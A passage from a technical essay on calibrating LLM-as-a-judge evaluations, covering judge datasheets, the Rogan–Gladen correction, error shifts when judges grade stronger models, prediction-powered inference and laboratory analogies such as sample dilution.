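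The threshold *β*ₖ is the quality at which the judge is as likely to give a score below *k* as a score of *k* or higher, so a strict judge has high thresholds. The discrimination *α* describes how sharply the judge separates outputs near that threshold, and it is low for an erratic judge. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, an output with a quality of 1.5 has an 88% chance of scoring at least 4 when *α* is 2, but only a 62% chance when *α* is 0.5.

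The first phase of the method examines consistency and needs no human labels. Choi and colleagues gave each judge the original prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version has its own *α* and *β*, but all four share the same qualities *θ*. The team then calculated two numbers:

- **Prompt consistency.** For each version, they measured how much quality varies among outputs with the same score. The standard deviation of this figure across versions, divided by its mean, should be below 0.10, a limit also common in analytical chemistry.
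- **Marginal reliability.** This is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. It should be above 0.7.

The second phase compares the judge with human raters using two measures. The first is the gap in quality between the judge's highest-scored and lowest-scored outputs, divided by the same gap for human raters. The second is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the judge's distribution of qualities would have to shift to match the human one.

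None of the seven judges met both first-phase limits on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for relevance, consistency and fluency in news summaries but not for coherence, where its prompt consistency was 0.29. The smaller GPT-4o-mini met them for coherence but missed badly on fluency, at 0.60. When the judges graded images, prompt consistency was between 0.16 and 1.32, so small edits to the prompt mattered in every case. A single range statement for "GPT-4o as a judge" would therefore be too broad, and each criterion needs its own entry.

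The formula resembles a calibration curve, since it relates the quality of an output to the judge's score. But in the first phase the qualities come from the judge's own scores, not from a reference, so a judge that consistently scored answers by length could pass that phase. Only the second phase tests whether the judge measures what people mean by quality, and it depends on human ratings of those outputs.

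### A datasheet for judges

Sensor manufacturers publish datasheets with figures such as sensitivity and noise. Usami and colleagues propose similar datasheets for AI judges and obtain the figures from artificial test answers. For each of ten tasks, they define five required elements and write answers containing the first element, the first two, and so on. Answers with more elements are better by construction, and all are similar in length.

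The datasheet first reports the judge's dark current, which the team measures on empty answers and on identical ones. It then describes how the judge behaves on pairs that contain the same elements in different words. For these pairs, the team separates judges that keep choosing the same text when the order changes from those that keep choosing the same position. Finally, the datasheet gives the *detection threshold*, which is the smallest difference, measured in elements, at which the judge picks the better answer at least 75% of the time.

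| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark current | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Names a winner between equally good answers | 100% | 99% | 26% |
| Equal pairs where it chose the same position twice | 97% | 53% | 8% |
| Equal pairs where it chose the same text twice | 3% | 45% | 0% |
| Detection threshold | 4 elements | 1 or less | 1 or less |

The two smaller judges, Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, almost always picked a winner between equally good answers. Swapping the order of the answers reveals nearly all of Llama's false preferences, but on almost half of the pairs Qwen2.5-14B preferred the same wording in either order, which a swap would not reveal as an error.

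The detection threshold acts as a lower limit. Llama-3.1-8B may be good enough to tell a complete answer from one with a single element, but not to compare two similar models. The instructions can change this limit. When the team told Qwen2.5-32B to declare a tie if answers differed only in wording or style, it stopped naming winners between equal answers. But when answers differed by one element, it chose the better one only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and declared a tie in the rest. Its success with differences of five elements was unaffected.

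The artificial answers make these figures precise but limit what we can conclude from them. Real answers differ in more than the number of elements they contain, and the team had no human labels for comparison. The figures are most useful for ruling judges out, because a judge that prefers one of two identical answers is unlikely to do better on real ones.

### A correction that suits one domain better than another

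A linear correction, which multiplies each score by one constant and adds another, is a simple remedy for a judge whose scores are consistently too high or too low. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) considered this correction in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which graded 242 customer-service calls handled by AI agents. About half the calls were about retail orders and half about telephone services. People graded the same calls on the same measures, such as efficiency and safety.

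In retail, the correlation between human and judge scores was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. In telecommunications, it was 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.59 for GPT-5. The team concludes that a separate linear correction for each measure is reasonable in retail but may not be enough in telecommunications.

The support for a correction in retail is weaker than these correlations suggest. Each correlation compares ten averages, one for each measure, so it shows only that measures with high human scores also tend to have high scores from the judge. A correction for one measure, such as safety, would need evidence that the judge's score rises with the human score from call to call within that measure, which these correlations do not provide. In addition, one of the ten measures is a count of conversational turns, with much larger values than the rest. Without it, the published averages for the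 other nine measures give correlations of 0.70 and 0.76 in retail and 0.43 and 0.44 in telecommunications, so the difference between domains is smaller but remains.

Scores for the safe handling of irreversible actions show more directly why the range statement should include the domain. In retail, people gave an average of 0.69 and GPT-4.1 gave 0.51, so multiplying GPT-4.1's score by 1.36 would match the human average. In telecommunications, people gave 0.99 and GPT-4.1 gave 0.20, which the retail factor would raise only to 0.27.

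The human reference was also uncertain for some measures. When three people counted how many turns the agent needed to recover from an error, their averages for one set of telecommunications calls were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A correction can't be more accurate than the reference it is based on. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava advise improving the instructions to human graders where the graders disagree this much.

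### A range statement for an invented judge

The table shows what a complete statement might look like for an imaginary judge that passes or fails solutions to mathematics problems. All the numbers are invented, and the uncertainties are expanded uncertainties. The last column is an informal estimate of current practice, not a survey result.

| Entry | Value | Rarely reported today? |
|---|---|---|
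| Instrument | Model version of 14 September 2026; prompt 4 and rubric 2, published in full; scores from 0 to 10, pass at 7; temperature 0; verdict reader 1.3 | Partly: the model's name is common, the rest is not |
| Measurand | Whether the solution is correct and complete, without partial credit | No |
| Reference | Labels from two mathematicians, with a third settling disagreements; about 2% of labels wrong | Partly: label errors are rare |
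| Values compared | 300 correct and 300 incorrect solutions | No |
| Domain and language | Algebra and analysis, in English | No |
| Difficulty | Problems that 20% to 80% of a fixed panel of models solve | **Yes** |
| Capability of authors | Six models that score 35% to 62% on a named mathematics test | **Yes** |
| Relation of authors to judge | None from the judge's own family | **Yes** |
| Combinations | At least 30 solutions for each combination of difficulty band, author group and label | **Yes** |
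| Length | 150 to 900 words; doubling the length with equal content raises the pass rate by 3 ± 2 points | **Yes** |
| Repeatability | Same verdict on 98% of repeated gradings | Partly |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 ± 0.03 | Partly |
| Specificity | 0.80 ± 0.05 overall; 0.86 ± 0.06 for authors scoring up to 48%, 0.74 ± 0.07 for those above | **Yes**, by author group |
| Equation | Accuracy = (pass rate − 0.20) / 0.70 | **Yes** |
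| Date and validity | 2 to 9 November 2026; void after any change to the instrument | **Yes** |

Suppose the judge passes 690 of 1,000 solutions from a new model. The equation gives an accuracy of 0.70, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.06 before any allowance for wrong labels. If the new model scores 55% on the mathematics test, it belongs with the stronger authors, so that group's specificity is a better choice. The accuracy is then 0.67 ± 0.07. The interval is slightly wider, partly because the stronger authors wrote only half of the incorrect solutions.

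A model that scores 80% on the test is outside the range, but the equation shows this only when its result is impossible. If the judge passed 95% of the model's solutions, the calculated accuracy would be 1.07. Chance could explain a result slightly above 1, but with 1,000 solutions an excess this large would suggest that the judge's sensitivity or specificity has changed. A pass rate of 85% would give a believable accuracy of 0.93, whether or not they had changed.

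## Reusing a judge's calibration on stronger models

The invented judge's equation, accuracy = (pass rate − 0.20) / 0.70, is a case of a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An evaluator who uses the equation on a model stronger than any in the calibration set is extrapolating. Algebra shows how large the error can be, but only measurements can show how much judges' error rates change from one model to the next.

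### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let *π* be a model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. A judge passes most of the correct answers and some of the incorrect ones, so its pass rate *p* has two parts:

*p* = *π* Se + (1 − *π*)(1 − Sp),

where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Collecting the terms in *π* gives *p* = *πJ* + 1 − Sp, where *J* is Youden's J. Solving for *π* gives the correction:

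*π* = (*p* + Sp − 1) / *J*.

If *J* is 0.70, two models whose accuracies differ by 10 points have pass rates that differ by only 7. Dividing by *J* recovers the 10-point difference, but it also magnifies any error in the pass rate. If *J* is 0.2, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a five-point error in the estimated accuracy.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction when a model's accuracy differs from the share of correct answers in the calibration set. They simulated a model that was right half the time and varied that share from 25% to 75%. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but three other estimators that use calibration data were biased whenever the share differed from the model's accuracy.

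A calibration can be reused only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, as they were for the simulated judge. This requires the error rates to depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt on both sets. That keeps the instrument the same, but the answers still come from a different model. Similarly, a screening test's error rates may stay the same in a town where a disease is more common, but change in one where patients have a milder form of it.

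An evaluator who knows what else affects the judge can relax the condition. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has an extension that lets those rates differ between regions of the output space. The extension could help if, for example, a new model writes more long answers than the old ones did, but not if it writes a kind of answer that the calibration set lacks.

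### A ranking that reverses

Suppose an evaluator calibrates a judge on answers from older models and finds a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The judge then grades two new models. The weaker one is 80% accurate and writes much like the older models. The stronger one is 90% accurate, but the judge rejects some of its correct answers because it cannot follow the arguments behind them. The judge's sensitivity on this model is therefore only 0.75.

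| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Judge's actual sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Judge's actual specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass rate | 0.76 | 0.695 |
| Estimate with the old calibration | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The stronger model comes out nine points behind instead of ten points ahead. If the evaluator had known the new sensitivity, *J* would have been 0.55 and the correction would have given 0.90.

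To find the error in general, let ΔSe and ΔSp be the shifts in sensitivity and specificity between the calibration set and the new model. They change the pass rate by *π* ΔSe − (1 − *π*) ΔSp. An evaluator who doesn't know about the shifts subtracts the old 1 − Sp and divides by the old *J*, so the error in the estimated accuracy is

(*π* ΔSe − (1 − *π*) ΔSp) / *J*.

In the example this is 0.9 × (−0.15) / 0.70, or −0.19. A much smaller shift would have reversed the ranking, since the two models tie when the sensitivity falls to about 0.82.

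If neither sensitivity nor specificity shifts by more than *δ*, the error is at most *δ*/*J*, because *π* and 1 − *π* add up to one. The error reaches this limit when the two move by *δ* in opposite directions, which happens when a judge becomes stricter, or more lenient, with every answer. For a *J* of 0.70 and a *δ* of 0.15, the limit is 0.21, or 21 points. Developers often care about much smaller differences. To be sure of ranking a new model correctly against an accurately measured one that is two points away, an evaluator using this judge would need a *δ* below 0.014.

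The graded model's accuracy determines which shift matters more. The table gives the error when one of the two rates falls by 0.10, again for a *J* of 0.70.

| True accuracy | Sensitivity falls by 0.10 | Specificity falls by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| 0.90 | −0.13 | +0.01 |

When a model has nearly mastered a benchmark, it gives few wrong answers that a judge could mistakenly accept, so most of the error comes from correct answers that the judge rejects. A loss of specificity causes more error when the model fails most of the benchmark, and it inflates the model's score.

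### Why the confidence interval leaves this out

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval for the corrected accuracy. Leaving out small adjustments for sample size, the square of its standard uncertainty is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *π*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*².

Here *n* is the number of answers the judge grades, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. Each of the three terms accounts for random sampling variation in one of these samples, but none accounts for differences between the old models' answers and the new model's.

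With 1,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 300 correct and 300 incorrect ones, the interval for the stronger model is 0.71 ± 0.06, but the true value is 0.90, more than three half-widths away. Ten times as many graded answers and calibration answers would narrow the interval to about ±0.02 around the same wrong estimate. The regression formula for PTB's torque transducer also left out this kind of error. An evaluator could widen the interval by *δ*/*J* to allow for it, but the old calibration set contains no information about *δ*.

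The error remains when two models are compared. When both estimates use the same calibration, the specificity drops out of the difference, which becomes (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/*J*. As long as *J* is positive, this has the same sign as the difference in raw pass rates, so a shared correction widens the gaps between models but never changes their ranking. In the example, it turns a raw difference of −0.065 into −0.093 ± 0.056, assuming the two models answered separate samples of questions. From this result, the evaluator would conclude with apparent confidence that the better model is worse.

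### Sign reversals on real questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, studies this failure in simulations and on real answers. In the simulations, one model was five points more accurate than the other, and the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity. Fiedler started with a weak judge, whose *J* was 0.3 on the first model, and raised its *J* on the second model in steps. The bias of the shared correction grew with the gap between the two values. Once the gap reached 0.3, the correction did worse than the raw pass rates: its bias was larger, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. A gap of only 0.05 pushed the correction's coverage below 95%, even for judges of moderate quality.

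The real answers came from two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, working on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the right option. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler treated Qwen as the established model and Gemma 3 as the challenger. He estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used them to correct both models' pass rates on the rest.

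In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, with 76.6% correct against 71.8%. But Mistral Large, as the judge, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was about 13 points behind on raw pass rates and 33 points behind after the shared correction, with an interval from 19 to 49. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Gemma 3 came out 22 points behind. The error formula accounts for most of the error in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy under Mistral Large, giving −0.46 when the actual error was −0.52.

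These results closely match the worked example, but probably for a different reason. Both judges are much larger than Gemma 3 12B, so its biology was probably not too advanced for them. They also had the same sensitivity to its correct answers, 74.6%. This suggests that the cause was how the answers were written, perhaps with reasoning that was incomplete once the answer letter was removed. A calibration can therefore fail on a new model even when the judge is more capable than that model.

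In mathematics, Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points. The shared correction put it 9 points behind with one judge and 6 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Across the four subjects tested (biology, mathematics, law and engineering) and both judges, the shared correction's interval contained the true difference in only two of eight cases.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between the two values as a warning sign. The difference was large enough to give a clear warning in biology, but in mathematics it was statistically compatible with zero. *J* also stays the same if sensitivity rises by 0.10 and specificity falls by 0.10, even though the error formula shows that this combination produces the largest error for shifts of that size. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's checklist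 also includes reporting both.

### How judges do on stronger models' answers

The most systematic measurements usually show a shift in a different direction from the one in the worked example. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the graded model became stronger, the judges' specificity fell substantially and their sensitivity rose slightly. The judges found stronger models' mistakes harder to spot.

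Such a shift makes the stronger model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the judge's specificity on it falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The old calibration then estimates the accuracy of a 90% accurate model at 0.95 and that of a 50% accurate model at 0.66. Both changes raise the estimate, but they partly offset each other in *J*, which falls by less than the specificity does.

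Zhou and colleagues also found a pattern that matches the worked example better. On harder problems, judges recognised a smaller share of correct answers, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. If evaluators give a stronger model harder questions, as they often do, the judge's sensitivity may fall even though the model's strength alone would raise it slightly. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that every judge tested graded other models' answers more accurately on questions it could answer correctly itself. This is consistent with a judge being unable to follow an argument, but the questions a judge gets wrong may also be harder to grade for other reasons.

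*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) separates some of these effects. It defines a question's supply as the share of correct answers among many attempts by the same model. Judges ranked correct answers above wrong ones much more reliably when supply was larger, even when the proportion of correct answers they saw was held fixed. The curve fitted to reliability against supply was halfway up at a supply of about 12%. So a judge may become more reliable on a given question as models improve at it. The curve also shifted with the difficulty of the questions and the model that wrote the answers, so one set of error rates would not describe the judge across all questions and models.

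Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older, weaker models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on stronger models' mathematics solutions. Retraining on the stronger models' answers recovered 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges transferred more easily to the older models' answers, where they scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. New questions could reduce accuracy more than a change of model, with judges scoring up to 10.2 points lower on questions they had not seen in training than on familiar ones.

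*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest published test of this kind. It uses 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of 2025. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours checking the solutions step by step, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. The team then tested 29 judges and reported their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. *J* is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

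| Judge | Balanced accuracy on whole solutions | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0% | 0.14 |

The weaker judges failed by accepting almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and rejected only about 16% of the flawed ones. Its *J* of 0.14 means the correction would multiply any unnoticed shift by about seven.

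But some judges still did well when grading answers from much stronger models. The small model gpt-oss-20B did nearly as well as GPT-5, which was partly grading its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, yet as a judge it was right far more often than chance. Checking a proof can be easier than finding one, so a judge does not always need to be as good at solving problems as the model it grades. However, the judges may not have had good reasons for their verdicts. When gpt-oss-20B had to name the first faulty step, its balanced accuracy was only 46%.

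Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised judge, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with solutions from weaker models, but 37.3 on the new set. The new problems were also harder and more open-ended, so the drop cannot be due entirely to the graded models being stronger.

These measurements do not support a standard allowance for *δ*. Specificity tends to fall as the graded model improves, but the size of the change varies between judges and tasks, and in Fiedler's biology questions sensitivity changed far more than specificity did. Finding *δ* for a particular judge and model requires labels on that model's answers.

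### Combining verdicts with fresh labels

Such labels are better used for *prediction-powered inference* than for repairing the old calibration. This method combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels on the same model's answers. Suppose the judge from the worked example grades 10,000 of the stronger model's answers and passes 69.5%. People then label a random 200 of the model's answers and accept 178, or 89%. The judge passes 136 of the same 200, or 68%. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 21 points too low, so the evaluator adds 21 points to 69.5% and gets 90.5%, without using the judge's old sensitivity or specificity.

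The same calculation can start from the human labels. People accepted 89% of the sample. The judge passed 68% of the sample and 69.5% overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual, so the method adds the 1.5-point difference to the human rate. Written this way, the estimate is the human acceptance rate plus *λ* times the difference between the judge's two pass rates, with *λ* equal to 1.

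Adding the full difference is a mistake when the judge is noisy. In the example, it would widen the interval from about ±4 points for the 200 labels alone to about ±6. A refinement called PPI++ sets *λ* to minimize the uncertainty. Here the best value is about 0.23, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 230 human labels alone. With a useless judge, *λ* would go to zero and the estimate would depend only on the human labels.

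Fiedler compared these methods on the MMLU-Pro answers. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in biology, with Mistral Large as the judge (the true lead was 4.8 points). It also gives the number of intervals, across all subjects and judges, that contained the true difference.

| Method | Gemma 3's lead in biology, with 95% interval | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −13 points (−17 to −8) | 2 of 8 |
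| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33 points (−49 to −19) | 2 of 8 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | 0 points (−64 to 53) | 8 of 8 |
| PPI++ with as many labels as the shared correction | 15 points (6 to 24) | 7 of 8 |
| PPI++ with twice as many labels | 14 points (9 to 20) | 6 of 8 |

Measuring each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but in biology the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. It correctly identified the better model but overestimated Gemma 3's lead. Eight cases are too few to establish how often its intervals generally contain the true value.

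PPI++ has this advantage only because it uses fresh labels. Fiedler proves that if an evaluator uses labels from an old model and chooses *λ* to avoid bias, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction, with *λ* equal to 1/*J*. Any method that shares a calibration between models has to divide by *J*.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference helps least with the newest models, where it would be most valuable. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit for judges whose verdicts match the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model they grade answers correctly. With such a judge, no unbiased method that relies on a random sample of true labels can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

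The proof uses the correlation *ρ* between verdicts and true labels. The verdicts multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), and under the stated condition *ρ*² is at most one half.

To see why the limit is plausible, suppose a model gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, and the judge rejects all 5 but also rejects 5 correct ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The judge is right 95% of the time, just like the model, yet its verdicts multiply the value of the labels by only 1.9. In the worked example, the factor is 1.15 for the stronger model and 1.75 for the weaker one, on which the judge works as calibrated.

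A judge that is much weaker than the models it grades can even reverse their ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. A model therefore loses a point for each question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100, and two models are right on all of those and some others. A model with 85 correct answers agrees with the judge on the 80 questions that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. A model with 95 correct answers scores 85, because it and the judge are both wrong on only 5 questions.

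In tests on two benchmarks, judges rarely more than doubled the value of the labels. Pass-or-fail verdicts achieved this only when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge state a probability instead helped somewhat, but the value of the labels still less than doubled for models at or near the judge's level.

The limit has exceptions. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the graded model, the factor can reach four. This may happen with Olympiad proofs, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged much better than it wrote. The limit also doesn't apply to the Rogan–Gladen correction with an old calibration, which needs no labels for the new model's outputs but assumes that the judge's error rates have not changed.

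### How many labels are enough

Lee and colleagues estimate the number of labels needed for a calibration. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of a very large set of answers, about 200 labelled answers bring the full width of the interval below 0.1. They suggest labelling about ten correct and ten incorrect answers first, and then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

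People could also ignore the judge and use those 200 labels on the new model's answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that calibrating the judge gives a narrower interval than this only when *J* is at least 0.71, and even then only for models that are right about half the time. None of seven judges was good enough on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

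Checking whether an old calibration still holds can take more labels than measuring the new model's accuracy directly. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the judge's *J* is 0.70, and the evaluator wants the unknown shift in sensitivity to add no more than 0.02 of error to the estimated accuracy. Sensitivity must then be known to within about 0.016, which takes roughly 1,400 labelled correct answers, whereas measuring accuracy directly to within 0.02 takes about 860 labels. A small check is still worthwhile because 50 labelled correct answers would usually reveal a large shift, such as a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.75.

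Some evaluators use a panel of several judges and fit a rule that predicts the human label from their verdicts. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested how many labels this takes, using seven judges, four datasets and between 20 and 800 labels. The most flexible rule is a table with the average human label for every combination of verdicts. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 combinations, so a few dozen labels leave most of the table empty. Simpler rules, such as an average or a weighted sum of the verdicts, had a lower average error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

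The benefit of extra labels depended on the dataset. On RewardBench, which tests judges on pairs of answers, the mean squared error of the simple rules was 0.024 with 50 labels and 0.023 with 800. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, it fell from 0.229 with 20 labels, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, to 0.186 with 300. The table did outperform the simple rules on artificial data in which the correct label depended on the joint pattern of six verdicts, but only once it had several hundred labels.

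The smallest of these budgets, 20 labels on LLMBar, covers only fitting the rule. Zhu and colleagues used another 100 labels to order the judges and 100 more to choose the panel's size and rule, for a total of 220. For moderate budgets, they suggest using a quarter of the labels to order the judges, half for fitting and a quarter for the final choice. The labels for fitting and testing came from the same datasets, so a panel that grades a new model's answers may need new labels.

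## Alternatives to extrapolation in laboratories and for AI judges

New labels avoid extrapolation, but they are expensive, and people may not be able to label the strongest models' work reliably. Laboratories have other options when a value falls outside the calibrated range. They can bring the object into range, extend the reference, test the extrapolation where the true value is known, or report "above range" instead of a number.

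### Diluting a sample

Suppose a drug assay is calibrated from 1 to 100 ng/ml (nanograms per millilitre) and a patient's blood plasma contains 600 ng/ml. The laboratory mixes one part of it with nine parts of drug-free plasma, measures 60 ng/ml and multiplies by ten. If the reading is uncertain by 5% and the mixing by 1%, the result is uncertain by about 5.1% (√(5² + 1²)). A sample of 6,000 ng/ml, diluted a hundredfold, would have about the same percentage uncertainty if the mixing were equally accurate.

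Dilution works only if mixing divides the concentration by the intended factor and changes nothing else that affects the reading. To check this, the laboratory prepares *dilution controls* by adding enough drug to drug-free plasma to exceed the calibrated range, then dilutes and measures them. For chemical methods, ICH recommends at least five repeats at each dilution factor. Their average should be within 15% of the true value, and their standard deviation should be at most 15% of the average. The laboratory should dilute with the same type of fluid as the sample. If that fluid is scarce, EMA's *ICH guideline M10 on bioanalytical method validation and study sample analysis* (2023) permits a similar one, as long as the laboratory treats the dilution controls the same way.

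The ICH (2024) training slides include a worked example for a ligand binding assay, in which antibodies or similar molecules attach to the drug and produce the signal. The limits for these assays are 20%. The control in the example contained 45,000 ng/ml.

| Dilution | Average after multiplying back | Error | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 39,117 ng/ml | −13% | 28% | Rejected |
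| 1:500 | 40,875 ng/ml | −9% | 8% | Accepted |
| 1:1,000 | 48,783 ng/ml | +8% | 5% | Accepted |

The average at 1:100 is within the limit, but one of the three dilution series gave only 26,300 ng/ml. The laboratory may therefore dilute patients' samples by factors from 500 to 1,000. So dilution has its own tested range. According to the slides, a laboratory that has successfully tested factors from 10 to 10,000 may use a factor of 500 without testing it, but needs further evidence before using a factor of 2.

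Controls are especially important for ligand binding assays because of the *hook effect*, in which a very high concentration suppresses the signal. Some of these assays produce a signal only when two antibodies attach to the same drug molecule. If there are far more drug molecules than antibodies, the two antibodies mostly attach to different molecules. An undiluted sample can then give a reading that looks normal but is much too low. ICH recommends also measuring the control undiluted to check for this effect.

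Patients' samples can also behave differently from controls, for example because a protein in the patient's blood binds the drug. If a laboratory suspects this, ICH recommends a test of *parallelism*, in which the laboratory dilutes a real sample to at least three concentrations and multiplies each result by its dilution factor. The standard deviation of the results should not exceed 30% of their average. The test doesn't require knowing the sample's true concentration, but it shows only whether the results agree with one another. A method that passes in one group of patients can fail in another.

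### Splitting a long answer into steps

The nearest counterpart for an AI judge is to split a long answer into steps. A judge that cannot evaluate a 50-step proof as a whole may still be able to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Instead of multiplying back, the evaluator combines the verdicts, for example by accepting the proof only if every step passes.

Combining verdicts also combines their errors. Suppose a judge accepts 99% of correct steps and rejects 80% of faulty ones, and its errors are independent. The table shows what happens when a flawed solution contains exactly one faulty step.

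| Steps | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 80.0% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 83.5% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 87.8% | 0.48 |

The judge rejects a larger share of flawed solutions as the number of steps grows, partly because it marks some correct steps as wrong. With 50 steps, it rejects about two in five correct solutions. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a judge that works well on single steps also works well on whole solutions.

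Long solutions whose correctness is already known would serve as the dilution controls. The evaluator would split each one into steps, have the judge grade them, combine the verdicts and compare the result with the known label. ICH recommends that the controls in a run be more concentrated than the samples being diluted, so these solutions should be at least as long and as hard as the ones the judge will grade. Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians check olympiad solutions line by line, and those could serve as controls for solutions of similar difficulty. One of their judges, gpt-oss-20B, was good at grading whole solutions but poor at identifying the first faulty step, so splitting an answer does not necessarily make it easier to grade.

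Controls beyond human ability are harder to produce. A chemist can make a sample far above the assay's range by weighing out more drug, which does not depend on the assay. An evaluator can insert an error into a correct proof, which also gives a known label, but a strong model's own errors may be much harder to notice than inserted ones. ICH recognises a similar problem with samples that a laboratory prepares itself, and recommends measuring some of the patients' samples again on another day.

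The evaluator could also borrow the parallelism test by splitting the same real answer into 5, 10 and 20 parts and comparing the combined verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the way of splitting affects the result, but agreement doesn't show that the verdict is correct, because the judge may have missed the same error in all three splits.

The comparison with dilution fails for errors that don't lie in any single step. Every drop of a well-mixed sample has the same concentration, so a small part represents the whole, but the parts of an answer differ and the relations between them matter. A proof might handle positive and negative numbers correctly but omit zero. A plan might contain ten purchases that are each affordable but together exceed the budget. A report might give one figure for a company's debt on page 3 and another on page 40.

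Checking every pair of steps would catch some of these errors, but 50 steps form 1,225 pairs, and none of them would contain a missing case. The judge also needs to check the whole answer for completeness, consistency and relevance to the question, which is part of the task that splitting was meant to avoid. If a language model does the splitting, it may also correct or omit the faulty line, and the dilution control would have to detect this.

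### Extending the reference

When many samples are too concentrated, ICH recommends raising the top of the calibration curve, if possible, instead of diluting each sample. The laboratory must then validate part of the method again. There is no fixed threshold for "many", but the training slides suggest considering how many samples are affected, how far above the range they are and what the study is for. PTB extended its torque reference by building its 5 MN·m machine, which relies on force and length. In both cases, the laboratory needs a way to establish the higher reference values without using the instrument it wants to calibrate.

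For AI judges, an alternative to extrapolation is to find labels that do not depend on a person's ability to grade the answer. Evaluators can get such labels by running tests, waiting for outcomes or using a proof checker.

Tests work for computer programs because an evaluator can run a program written by any model and compare its output with the expected one. But a finite set of tests can miss errors. *VeriBench* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, reports that researchers repeatedly had to strengthen popular coding benchmarks after finding bugs in programs that had passed the earlier tests. Missed bugs produce wrong labels, which distort the calibration. If a judge rejects a program because of a real bug that the tests missed, the evaluator counts the correct verdict as an error and underestimates the judge's sensitivity.

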